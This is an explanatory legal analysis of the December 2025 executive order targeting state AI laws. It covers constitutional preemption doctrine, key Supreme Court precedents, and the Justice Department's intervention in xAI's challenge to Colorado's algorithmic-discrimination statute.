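# Whether a presidential executive order can override state AI regulation

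## What does the December 2025 order tell federal agencies to do?

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directs several federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress had passed no general AI law, but several states had passed their own. Colorado had enacted a statute against discrimination by automated decision systems, and California had imposed transparency duties on developers of the most powerful models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, eight days after the order. At the signing of the order, David Sacks, the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, said that there were more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and that more than 100 had already passed, according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order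 To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025).

The order cancels none of these laws. Baker Botts's *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes it as the start of a sequence of agency actions that could lead to lawsuits, new guidance on existing statutes and conditions on federal money. How each of these could affect a state law depends partly on the kind of law.

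### Statutes, regulations, executive orders and preemption

A statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under a power granted by statute. An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, that such an order has legal effect only where it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Those powers are often enough to direct the executive branch. George Washington used one of the first executive orders to ask the heads of his departments to report on their affairs, and a 1948 order barred racial discrimination in the armed forces. Executive orders usually affect people outside government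 only indirectly, through what officials do in response, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) noted. A later president can generally revoke an executive order.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over any state law to the contrary. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sets out the kinds that the Supreme Court recognises:

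- **Express preemption** occurs when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it barred states from making laws "relating to a price, route, or service" of an airline. The Supreme Court later held that this clause displaced state rules against deceptive fare advertisements.
- **Field preemption** occurs when federal law fills a whole subject and leaves the states no room, even for rules that agree with it. In 1941 the Court set aside a Pennsylvania law that made foreign nationals register with the state, because Congress had already built a complete registration system.
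- **Conflict preemption** occurs when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court's own illustration is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. No avocado is lawful under both.

In each of these cases, a statute or a regulation authorised by statute displaces the state law. The order is neither, so four of its sections (3, 6, 7 and 8) direct officials to look for such a law among those already in force or to try to produce a new one. A fifth section uses federal funding instead.

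### Purpose, timing and deadlines

Trump issued the order after Congress had twice declined in 2025 to block state AI laws. In July, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a ten-year moratorium, and lawmakers later kept similar language out of the annual defence bill. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the administration stopped waiting because of the second refusal. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a draft of the order leaked on 20 November and that the White House apparently paused it during Congress's second failed attempt.

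The order, which the Federal Register published in 2025 as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, has nine sections and fewer than 1,400 words. Section 1 lists three complaints: that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; that some state laws push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some reach beyond the state's own borders. Section 2, a single sentence, commits the United States to keeping its global dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

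The order's later sections use that sentence as the test for which state laws to target. The order does not define "AI law", "onerous" or "minimally burdensome", so the officials who apply the test have a great deal of discretion.

The final text singles out only one state law, Colorado's. The leaked draft had also attacked California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write and publish safety protocols, and had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) found the two versions nearly identical in substance. He thought deleting the reference to SB 53 lowered the chance that the administration would target that law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

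The table gives the working parts of the order. The dates count 30 or 90 days from the signing.

| Section | Who acts | Legal tool | Deadline | Does it wait for another step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | AI Litigation Task Force, to bring lawsuits | 10 January 2026 | No |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Published evaluation of state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Policy notice on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | The list of excluded states depends on section 4 |
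| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | Review of possible grant conditions | None | No |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Yes, for section 4 |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Policy statement on deceptive practices | 11 March 2026 | No |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Legislative proposal to Congress | None | No, but only Congress can enact it |

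### Lawsuits and the list of "onerous" laws

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy in section 2. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Its lawyers are to consult Sacks and other senior White House staff about which laws to challenge.

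The Task Force targets state laws that are inconsistent with White House policy, but it needs a legal ground to have them struck down. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also covers laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The preemption ground oddly leaves out federal statutes, so arguments based on them would have to fall under this last category, as would free speech arguments. The Attorney General's judgment determines only whether to sue, and a court decides whether the state law is unlawful.

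Section 4 required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws within 90 days. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws that Commerce should refer to the Task Force. At a minimum, it must cover state laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce may also identify state laws that promote innovation.

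The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) uses a hiring example to explain the phrase about truthful outputs, the least familiar idea in the order. Suppose a model recommends the best candidate for a job, and its developer adjusts the recommendations to comply with a state ban on algorithmic discrimination. On the order's theory, the original output was truthful, and the state has made the developer depart from it. The baseline is therefore whatever the model produced from its training data, and the order does not address whether that output was accurate.

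The order does not require the Task Force to wait for Commerce's list before suing. The Task Force's targets include the laws on the list "if appropriate", so the Attorney General may use the list, ignore it or sue before it exists. Baker Botts, writing before the March deadline, thought the planned sequence partly explained why the Task Force had not yet sued anyone.

### Money

Section 5 has two parts that differ in reach. The first concerns the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. In June 2025 the administration restructured the programme and withdrew its approval for spending on anything other than building networks. That left about $21 billion in what the order calls non-deployment funds. Section 5(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to issue a policy notice making states with "onerous"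 AI laws ineligible for this money. The notice must also describe how a patchwork of state AI rules threatens broadband construction. This requirement is meant to connect the condition to the programme's purpose.

A state risks the penalty in section 5(a) only if the Commerce evaluation identifies one of its laws, so without the evaluation the notice applies to no state. The notice and the evaluation were due on the same day, so Commerce could in principle have announced the penalty and the affected states together.

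Section 5(b) is broader and vaguer. It requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice over who gets the money, and determine whether it may attach a condition about state AI law. A state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already has one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The condition covers any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including those on the Commerce list and those the Task Force has challenged in court, whether or not it has won. Agencies must consult Sacks, a requirement Bullock noticed was missing from the leaked draft, but they have no deadline.

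### The two commissions

Section 6 directs the chairman of the FCC, which regulates telecommunications, to open a proceeding on a possible national standard for reporting and disclosure about AI models, which would override any state law that conflicted with it. The likely targets are state transparency statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The chairman has 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when Commerce publishes its identification of onerous state laws. If Commerce had published on its deadline of 11 March 2026, the FCC would have had until 9 June. But only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so the FCC's 90 days did not begin on schedule.

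The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 7 gave its chairman until 11 March to issue a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI models, and the chairman did not have to wait for anyone else to act first. A policy statement is an agency's published view of the law it enforces and, unlike a regulation, is not binding. This one "must explain the circumstances" in which the ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

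The order directs the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws, which assumes that it sometimes does. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet issued with the order, is more tentative. It describes the FTC's task as determining "whether" state laws that force companies to embed diversity policies in their models cause those companies to break federal law.

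### The proposal to Congress and its exceptions

Section 8 directs Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. It sets no deadline. The recommendation has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, but an enacted version could override state laws directly, while the rest of the order relies on indirect means.

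This section also contains the order's exceptions, none of which appeared in the leaked draft. The proposal may not seek to preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on:

- child safety;
- computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms";
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

The last item does not specify who determines them. Gibson Dunn attributed the additions to intense pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida, which were working on their own AI laws.

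The order's exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing apply only to the proposal to Congress. Nothing in section 3 stops the Task Force from suing over such laws, and nothing in section 5 stops an agency from withholding a grant because of them. Many readers thought the exceptions covered the whole order, and Sacks encouraged that reading at the signing, where Hendrix recorded him saying, "Kids safety, we're going to protect".

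Bullock made this point within days of the signing. He also reported that some commentators on the right had replied that agencies would in practice leave child-safety laws alone. They may well be right, since child safety is popular with voters in both parties. Bullock doubted that a blanket policy would hold, because the category has no clear limits and a legislature could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as measures to protect children. In any case, Sacks's assurance is a statement of intent, which officials can drop without amending the order.

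### Where the order limits itself

Several phrases limit the order to powers the agencies already have. Section 9 requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has appropriated, and it preserves any authority that a statute gives an agency. Commerce must exclude states from the broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", a qualification that the White House fact sheet omits. Other agencies need only determine whether they "may" impose conditions on funding, and the FCC need only determine "whether" to adopt a standard.

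This wording affects what agencies must do. An agency complies with section 5(b) if it reviews its grants and concludes that Congress did not allow it to add a condition about AI. The FCC would likewise comply fully with section 6 if it opened its proceeding, decided that it has no power over AI developers, and ended the proceeding there.

The same phrases make the order hard to challenge directly. Gibson Dunn expected that if a state sued over the order itself, the government would argue that the suit was premature, since little in the text takes effect until an agency acts. The Supreme Court has also held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging agency decisions, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions. Richards notes, however, that courts can review what an agency does to carry out an order. A state would therefore probably have to wait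 and challenge a particular lawsuit, funding notice or ruling.

Section 9 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so even a developer that supports the order could not rely on it to get a court to make Commerce publish its evaluation on time.

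## Why can an executive order not cancel a state law by itself?

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, ranks the Constitution, the laws of the United States, and treaties above state law. It does not include a president's policy, so an executive order can displace a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power to make the rule the order contains. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that neither gives him that power over state AI laws.

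Lawyers who advise companies largely agree that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* states that only Congress can override state legislation, which is slightly too strong because some executive orders have displaced state law. Bullock wrote more carefully that a president "generally" cannot override state law.

### Policies and priorities are not laws

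The Supreme Court ruled in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that federal enforcement priorities alone cannot override a state law. Kansas had convicted three men, none of them authorised to work in the United States, for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. They argued that a 1986 immigration act left such cases to federal prosecutors, who might prefer, for example, to seek a worker's cooperation in a bigger case. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Supremacy Clause gives precedence to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers". He added that any federal rule that displaces a state law must come from the Constitution or a valid statute.

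The remark about priorities went further than the case required, since federal authorities had played a part in all three cases and the federal government supported Kansas. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, pointed out that the remark is also in tension with *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where the majority relied on Homeland Security memoranda about enforcement priorities when it struck down part of a state immigration law. But Congress had already written a detailed immigration code when Arizona passed its law, and it has written no such code for AI.

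Supporters of preemption might reply that the lack of a federal code is itself federal policy, because the national government has chosen not to regulate AI companies and the states are undoing that choice. Oil companies made almost the same argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. ISLA Petroleum Corp.* (1988). During the 1973 oil embargo, Congress told the president to regulate petroleum prices and expressly displaced conflicting state rules. The president's authority expired in September 1981. When Puerto Rico limited petroleum wholesalers' profit margins in 1986, the companies argued that Congress had replaced price controls with a free market that states had to respect.

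All eight justices who took part in the case rejected this. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that some members of Congress may have wanted a free market, but "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". He added that the expired controls had not left behind "a preemptive grin without a statutory cat", meaning preemption without a statute to support it. The phrase came from the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, which argued under the heading "Only an operative federal statute can preempt state law".

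Scalia recognized one exception, for cases where Congress regulates a field comprehensively and deliberately leaves part of it unregulated. Courts may then infer that states must leave that part unregulated too. They cannot draw that inference about AI while there is no comprehensive federal scheme for regulating it.

### Three categories of presidential power

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on what a president may do without Congress. During the Korean War, a few hours before a national steelworkers' strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three.

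Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion, reprinted in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, found no authority for the seizure in any act of Congress or in the Constitution. He wrote that the president's part in lawmaking is to recommend laws and to veto them. But Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy and authorised an official to make further rules under it.

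Courts now rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, which Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reprints in abridged form. Jackson thought that a president's power varies with the position Congress has taken, and he described three situations:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
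- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on independent constitutional powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" where authority is shared or uncertain, and where Congress's inaction may in practice invite the president to act.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb": the president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the same subject.

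Most of the December 2025 order raises no difficulty under this scheme. The president may tell the Attorney General to look for lawsuits to bring and tell advisers to draft a bill, because they are his subordinates. A difficulty would arise if he claimed that an order itself displaced state law, for example by declaring Colorado's AI statute void.

The president could not claim Congress's authorisation for an order voiding state AI laws. It is harder to decide whether Congress has been silent or opposed. In 2025 it twice refused to block state AI laws, the first time by 99 votes to 1 in the Senate. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests these refusals could mean that Congress does not want to shut the states out. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black gave weight to a similar refusal, Congress's rejection in 1947 of an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize businesses in emergencies.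 On that approach, an order voiding state AI laws would defy Congress's implied will.

There is a respectable argument the other way. Jackson relied on three policies that Congress had enacted on the seizure of property, but Congress has enacted nothing comparable to protect state AI laws. The measures Congress rejected in 2025 were bans it would have imposed itself, so in rejecting them it did not consider giving the president the power to impose one. *ISLA* also supports this reading, because its reasoning that an unenacted wish for a free market is not law applies equally to an unenacted wish to let the states regulate.

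I would not expect the outcome to depend on this.

Even if Congress has been silent on a subject, the president still needs his own constitutional power over it, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

### A presidential memorandum and Texas law

*Youngstown* was a dispute between a president and private companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied the same framework to a president who tried to override a state's law. His attempt had better legal support than the December 2025 order has.

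Texas had convicted José Medellín, a Mexican national, of murder. The police had not told him of his right under a treaty, the Vienna Convention, to have his consulate notified. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed him and other Mexican prisoners a fresh review of their cases. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused, because state law restricted repeated challenges to a conviction and Medellín had already brought one.

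The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It called the president's interests "plainly compelling", since they included relations with foreign governments and respect for international law, but it found no legal power behind the memorandum. The government offered several sources:

- **The treaties.** These bound the United States internationally but were "non-self-executing", meaning that they had no force in American courts until Congress passed a law to carry them out. By trying to give them that force alone, Bush had acted against the understanding on which the Senate ratified them, so his power was at its lowest.
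- **Congress's acquiescence.** The government pointed to earlier disputes in which Congress had not objected to a president's response to the international court. In none of them had the president displaced state law. In a 1998 case the Secretary of State had merely written to Virginia's governor to ask for a stay of execution, and the government had told the Court that its available measures included "only persuasion".
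- **The power to settle claims with foreign countries.** The Court accepted that this power exists but found it too narrow to let a president reopen state criminal judgments.

Medellín also cited the president's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Court replied that this duty allows a president to execute laws, not to make them.

Bush could at least point to treaties that the Senate had approved and to an international judgment against the United States, but Trump has neither for AI. The Cato Institute's *Medellín v. Texas* records that Ted Cruz argued the case against Bush's memorandum as Texas's solicitor general. In 2025, as a senator, Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws by proposing a moratorium as an amendment to a bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting.

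### Executive orders with a statute behind them

The clearest counterexample is a libel case against a postal union in Richmond, Virginia. In 1970 the union's newsletter printed a "List of Scabs" naming letter carriers who had not joined. The list appeared beside a definition, usually attributed to the novelist Jack London, that describes a scab as having "a corkscrew soul". Three of the carriers sued under Virginia's libel law and won $165,000 in total.

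In *Old Dominion Branch No. 496 v. Austin* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a damages award under Virginia law because it conflicted with an executive order. Executive Order 11491, issued in 1969, gave federal employees the right to form and join unions. The Court read it as protecting heated union speech unless the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Virginia's law allowed damages for speech that the order protected.

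Justice Thurgood Marshall explained in a footnote why an executive order could do this. Congress had passed a statute allowing the president to "prescribe regulations for the conduct of employees in the executive branch", and the federal government has a strong interest in managing its own workforce. The 1969 order therefore had Congress's authorisation, which is when Jackson thought presidential power was greatest.

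The December 2025 order differs on each point that mattered to Marshall. Its opening line in the Federal Register cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute. The statutes it cites later concern specific matters, such as the broadband programme and the FTC's ban on deception, and none gives the president a general power over state AI laws. AI developers are not federal employees. The 1969 order also created rights that a state law could violate, but section 9 of the 2025 order disclaims any intention to create rights enforceable against the government "or any other person". A company that Colorado sued could not use the order as a defence.

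Presidents can also bind federal contractors by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* explains that courts generally uphold such orders under a procurement statute if the requirement is reasonably connected to economy and efficiency in government purchasing. A president could use that power to set terms for AI companies that sell to the government, but cancelling a state's rules for everyone else would go far beyond that.

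Even an authorised order does not displace every state law on its subject. A Colorado trial court held that two federal statutes and several executive orders preempted the state's ban on racial discrimination as applied to an airline's hiring. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Colorado Anti-Discrimination Commission v. Continental Air Lines* (1963) and allowed Colorado to enforce its law. It saw no sign that the president had meant his orders to displace state laws with the same aim.

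### Foreign affairs and the AI race

The administration could make its best argument in foreign affairs, where presidents have more independent power. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that carried out the agreement to free American hostages in Iran. The orders suspended American companies' lawsuits against Iran and sent the claims to an international tribunal. The Court reasoned in part that Congress had long accepted such settlements.

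The Court went further in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). Many European insurers had never paid out on policies that Jewish families held before the Second World War. California required any insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies it had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, including the names of holders and beneficiaries, according to *California's Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act and American Preemption Doctrine*. Meanwhile, President Bill Clinton made agreements with Germany and other countries to handle such claims through a voluntary process. Although the agreements did not bar state disclosure laws, five justices held that California's law interfered with the national government's conduct of foreign relations.

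Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by three other justices, both liberal and conservative. According to a commentary on FindLaw, she would have required an actual conflict between the state law and the terms of an agreement, and she thought the claim of conflict was especially weak because the law only required disclosure.

*Garamendi* is useful to the administration because a state disclosure law gave way to a president's policy in that case, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are also disclosure laws. The order ties AI leadership to "national and economic security" and refers to a race with adversaries. Trump made the comparison with China explicit in remarks quoted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*: "We have to be unified". A government lawyer could argue that the country needs a single policy in its rivalry and negotiations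 with China, and that a few states weaken its position by setting their own terms for the leading developers.

One appeals court decision would support this argument. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that an informal executive policy against recognising the Armenian genocide could displace a California law that recognised it (Noorbaloochi, 2015). On that reasoning, a president might not need an international agreement. Critics objected that the decision contradicted *Medellín*. Noorbaloochi replied that *Medellín* was an unusual case, partly because Bush's memorandum conflicted so sharply with what Congress wanted. That reply is a problem for the administration, because Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws.

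*Garamendi's Unspoken Assumptions* (Breedon, 2007) discusses state limits on greenhouse gases, which, like state AI laws, are domestic rules on a subject with worldwide stakes. It argues that *Garamendi* assumed three things: a formal source of law, a connection to a foreign entity, and some indication that the executive meant to preempt the state law. The administration's hostility to state AI laws may satisfy the third. There is no obvious formal source, because an executive order setting out a domestic policy is not an agreement with another country. The foreign connection is also weak, because Colorado's AI statute concerns how companies treat people in Colorado, whereas California's insurance law covered the same claims that American diplomats were negotiating over.

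*Medellín* narrows the exception further. There the U.S. Supreme Court described its claims-settlement cases, including *Garamendi*, as covering "a narrow set of circumstances" and resting on a practice more than 200 years old. Presidents have no comparable history of setting aside state business regulation to help American companies compete abroad. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court relied on an act of Congress to strike down Massachusetts's sanctions on Burma, even though the state was plainly interfering in foreign policy.

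The argument from the AI race would also let a president cancel many other state laws, since state taxes, electricity prices and employment laws all affect how well American AI companies compete with Chinese ones. Truman's case for seizing the steel mills was more immediate, because American troops were fighting in Korea and nearly all their weapons needed steel, but the Court still held that the decision belonged to Congress. A court would therefore probably reject the national security argument for the December 2025 order. The president would have a stronger case if he made an international agreement on AI and a state law conflicted with it.

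### When Congress has supplied the power

A president's administration can do much more when a statute authorizes it to act. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

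Congress has delegated power over exports by statute, mainly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department could therefore act against Anthropic without a new law, although a court might still have to decide whether a particular use of export controls is within the statute. The department's action also applied to a company, which could not offer two products for a period of less than three weeks, and it changed no state law.

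### What the order claims for itself

The order's own text is consistent with these limits. Section 1 says that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and that the resulting framework must forbid conflicting state laws, so the prohibition would come from that future framework. "Until such a national standard exists", the administration is to "check" the most onerous state laws. The White House fact sheet refers to challenging laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful", and a state law can be preempted only by a federal law other than the order.

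Supporters of the order also want Congress to act. The America First Policy Institute, which praises Trump's record on AI, wants Congress to establish the federal standards. Section 8 of the order calls for a legislative proposal, which uses the president's power to recommend laws. Black expressly recognised that power in *Youngstown*.

The order may still influence states even though it cannot bind them. An article in Lawfare accepts that the order "did not formally preempt state law" but argues that coordinated pressure from federal agencies can, over time, change how states make law. A legislature may drop an AI bill because it fears a lawsuit or losing a grant.

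## Can the Justice Department get state AI laws struck down in court?

A federal court can bar a state from enforcing its own law, which a president cannot do by order. In 2026 the Justice Department backed two lawsuits against state AI laws, both filed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It joined the suit over Colorado's law in April, and the state replaced that law before any judge ruled on it. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI in the suit over a Minnesota law, and in October an appeals court put that law on hold while the case continues. The department does not appear to have filed its own suit against a state AI law, though a little-publicized case could have escaped notice.

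### What the government has to show

The Task Force needs a legal ground that does not depend on the order. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so the Task Force has more basis for constitutional claims than for claims that federal law preempts state law.

The government must also have the right to bring the claim. The immunity that protects states from most private suits does not protect them from suits by the United States, and the Justice Department has often sued them in its own name. The immigration case *Arizona v. United States* began as one of these suits.

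The Justice Department's authority to sue is less certain when the constitutional right belongs to someone else. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not sue over police violations of residents' rights because Congress had not authorised such a suit. In 2021, the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the United States could sue Texas over an abortion law that only private citizens could enforce, then dismissed the case without deciding the question. Free speech claims against AI laws raise the same difficulty because the right belongs to the company. A claim about interstate commerce may be easier to bring. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Court let the government sue, without a specific statute, to end a rail strike that was blocking interstate trade.

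A state can keep enforcing its law after a suit is filed unless the court grants an injunction, an order that forbids officials to enforce it. Before granting a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is pending, a judge considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, how the hardships on each side compare, and what the public interest requires. The judge can therefore deny the injunction without ruling on whether the law is constitutional. If a company wins an injunction, it may protect only that company, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that an injunction should generally go no further than the plaintiff needs.

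The Justice Department can take part in such a case in three ways:

| Form | Who starts the case | What the United States can do | Use against state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit against a state | The United States | Bring its own claims, seek an injunction, appeal | None known |
| Intervention | Somebody else, here a company | Become a party, with its own complaint and its own right to seek an injunction | Colorado, April 2026 |
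| Statement of interest | Somebody else, here a company | Give the court its views without becoming a party | Minnesota, August 2026 |

A judge has to decide a party's claims but may ignore a statement of interest.

### Colorado's law and xAI's suit

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, education, lending, housing, health care and insurance. The law placed duties on the companies that build these systems (developers) and the companies that use them (deployers).

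Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The statute defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age, disability or religion. This definition covered disparate impact, a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, even when no one intended it. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues list the other main duties in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination its intended uses might create. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when a system had played a part in a decision about them.

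Under the law, using an AI system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as algorithmic discrimination. This exemption became central to the litigation.

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the law from the start. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it, and within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called the law "really problematic", but a special session of the legislature that month agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, quotes Polis and Weiser in its opening pages.

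The company sued Weiser in his official capacity, which is the usual way for a private plaintiff to get around a state's immunity. Only the attorney general could enforce SB 24-205, and each violation could cost $20,000. xAI said that the law covered its chatbot, Grok, because customers can use it to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. It brought six constitutional claims, by the count of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, of four main kinds:

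- **Free speech.** The law would make xAI change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on race and diversity, and would force it to make disclosures.
- **Interstate commerce.** The law would apply wherever an AI system affected a single Colorado resident, even though xAI has no office in the state.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" were too unclear for a company to know what the law required.
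- **Equal protection.** The diversity exemption allowed the kinds of discrimination that Colorado favoured.

### How the Justice Department joined

The United States asked to intervene on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is "of general public importance". The Acting Attorney General had certified this, and Weiser did not object. By joining xAI's case, the department avoided the question of whether it could have brought an equal protection suit alone.

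The government's complaint makes no claim about interstate commerce. Cooper and colleagues found that it does not mention the law's effects across state lines, and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes it as relying exclusively on equal protection. This is surprising because the order names interstate commerce as a ground for the Task Force's suits. The department may have omitted the claim partly because its right to join under the 1964 Act depended on an equal protection claim. xAI had also already raised the commerce argument, so the government could leave it to the company.

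The Task Force's role in this is unclear. The Justice Department's (2026) announcement of the intervention quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the Task Force. Harmeet Dhillon, of the Civil Rights Division, said that Colorado was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. But the complaint cites the December order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg, and Colorado's was the only state law the order had singled out. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the administration's first litigation move against state regulation of AI. The department intervened without the Commerce evaluation, which was then more than six weeks late.

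### The equal protection argument

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts rarely uphold state laws that treat people differently based on race, and they require a strong justification for distinctions based on sex. The government argued that SB 24-205 would cause companies to treat people differently based on race or sex, even though the law did not openly tell them to.

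The government's reasoning starts from liability for disparate impact. An AI system's outputs will inevitably differ somewhat between groups, so a company that could be liable for those differences would monitor its results by race and sex and adjust the system until the differences shrank. As the government writes in its complaint, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model recommends 30 men and 20 women for 50 interviews. An employer that wanted equal numbers would have to interview 25 of each. Five men would lose interviews because they were men, and under the government's theory the state would be responsible.

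The government can find support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination under the federal employment statute. It did not decide whether disparate-impact laws are constitutional, but Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that such laws place "a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would eventually have to face that question.

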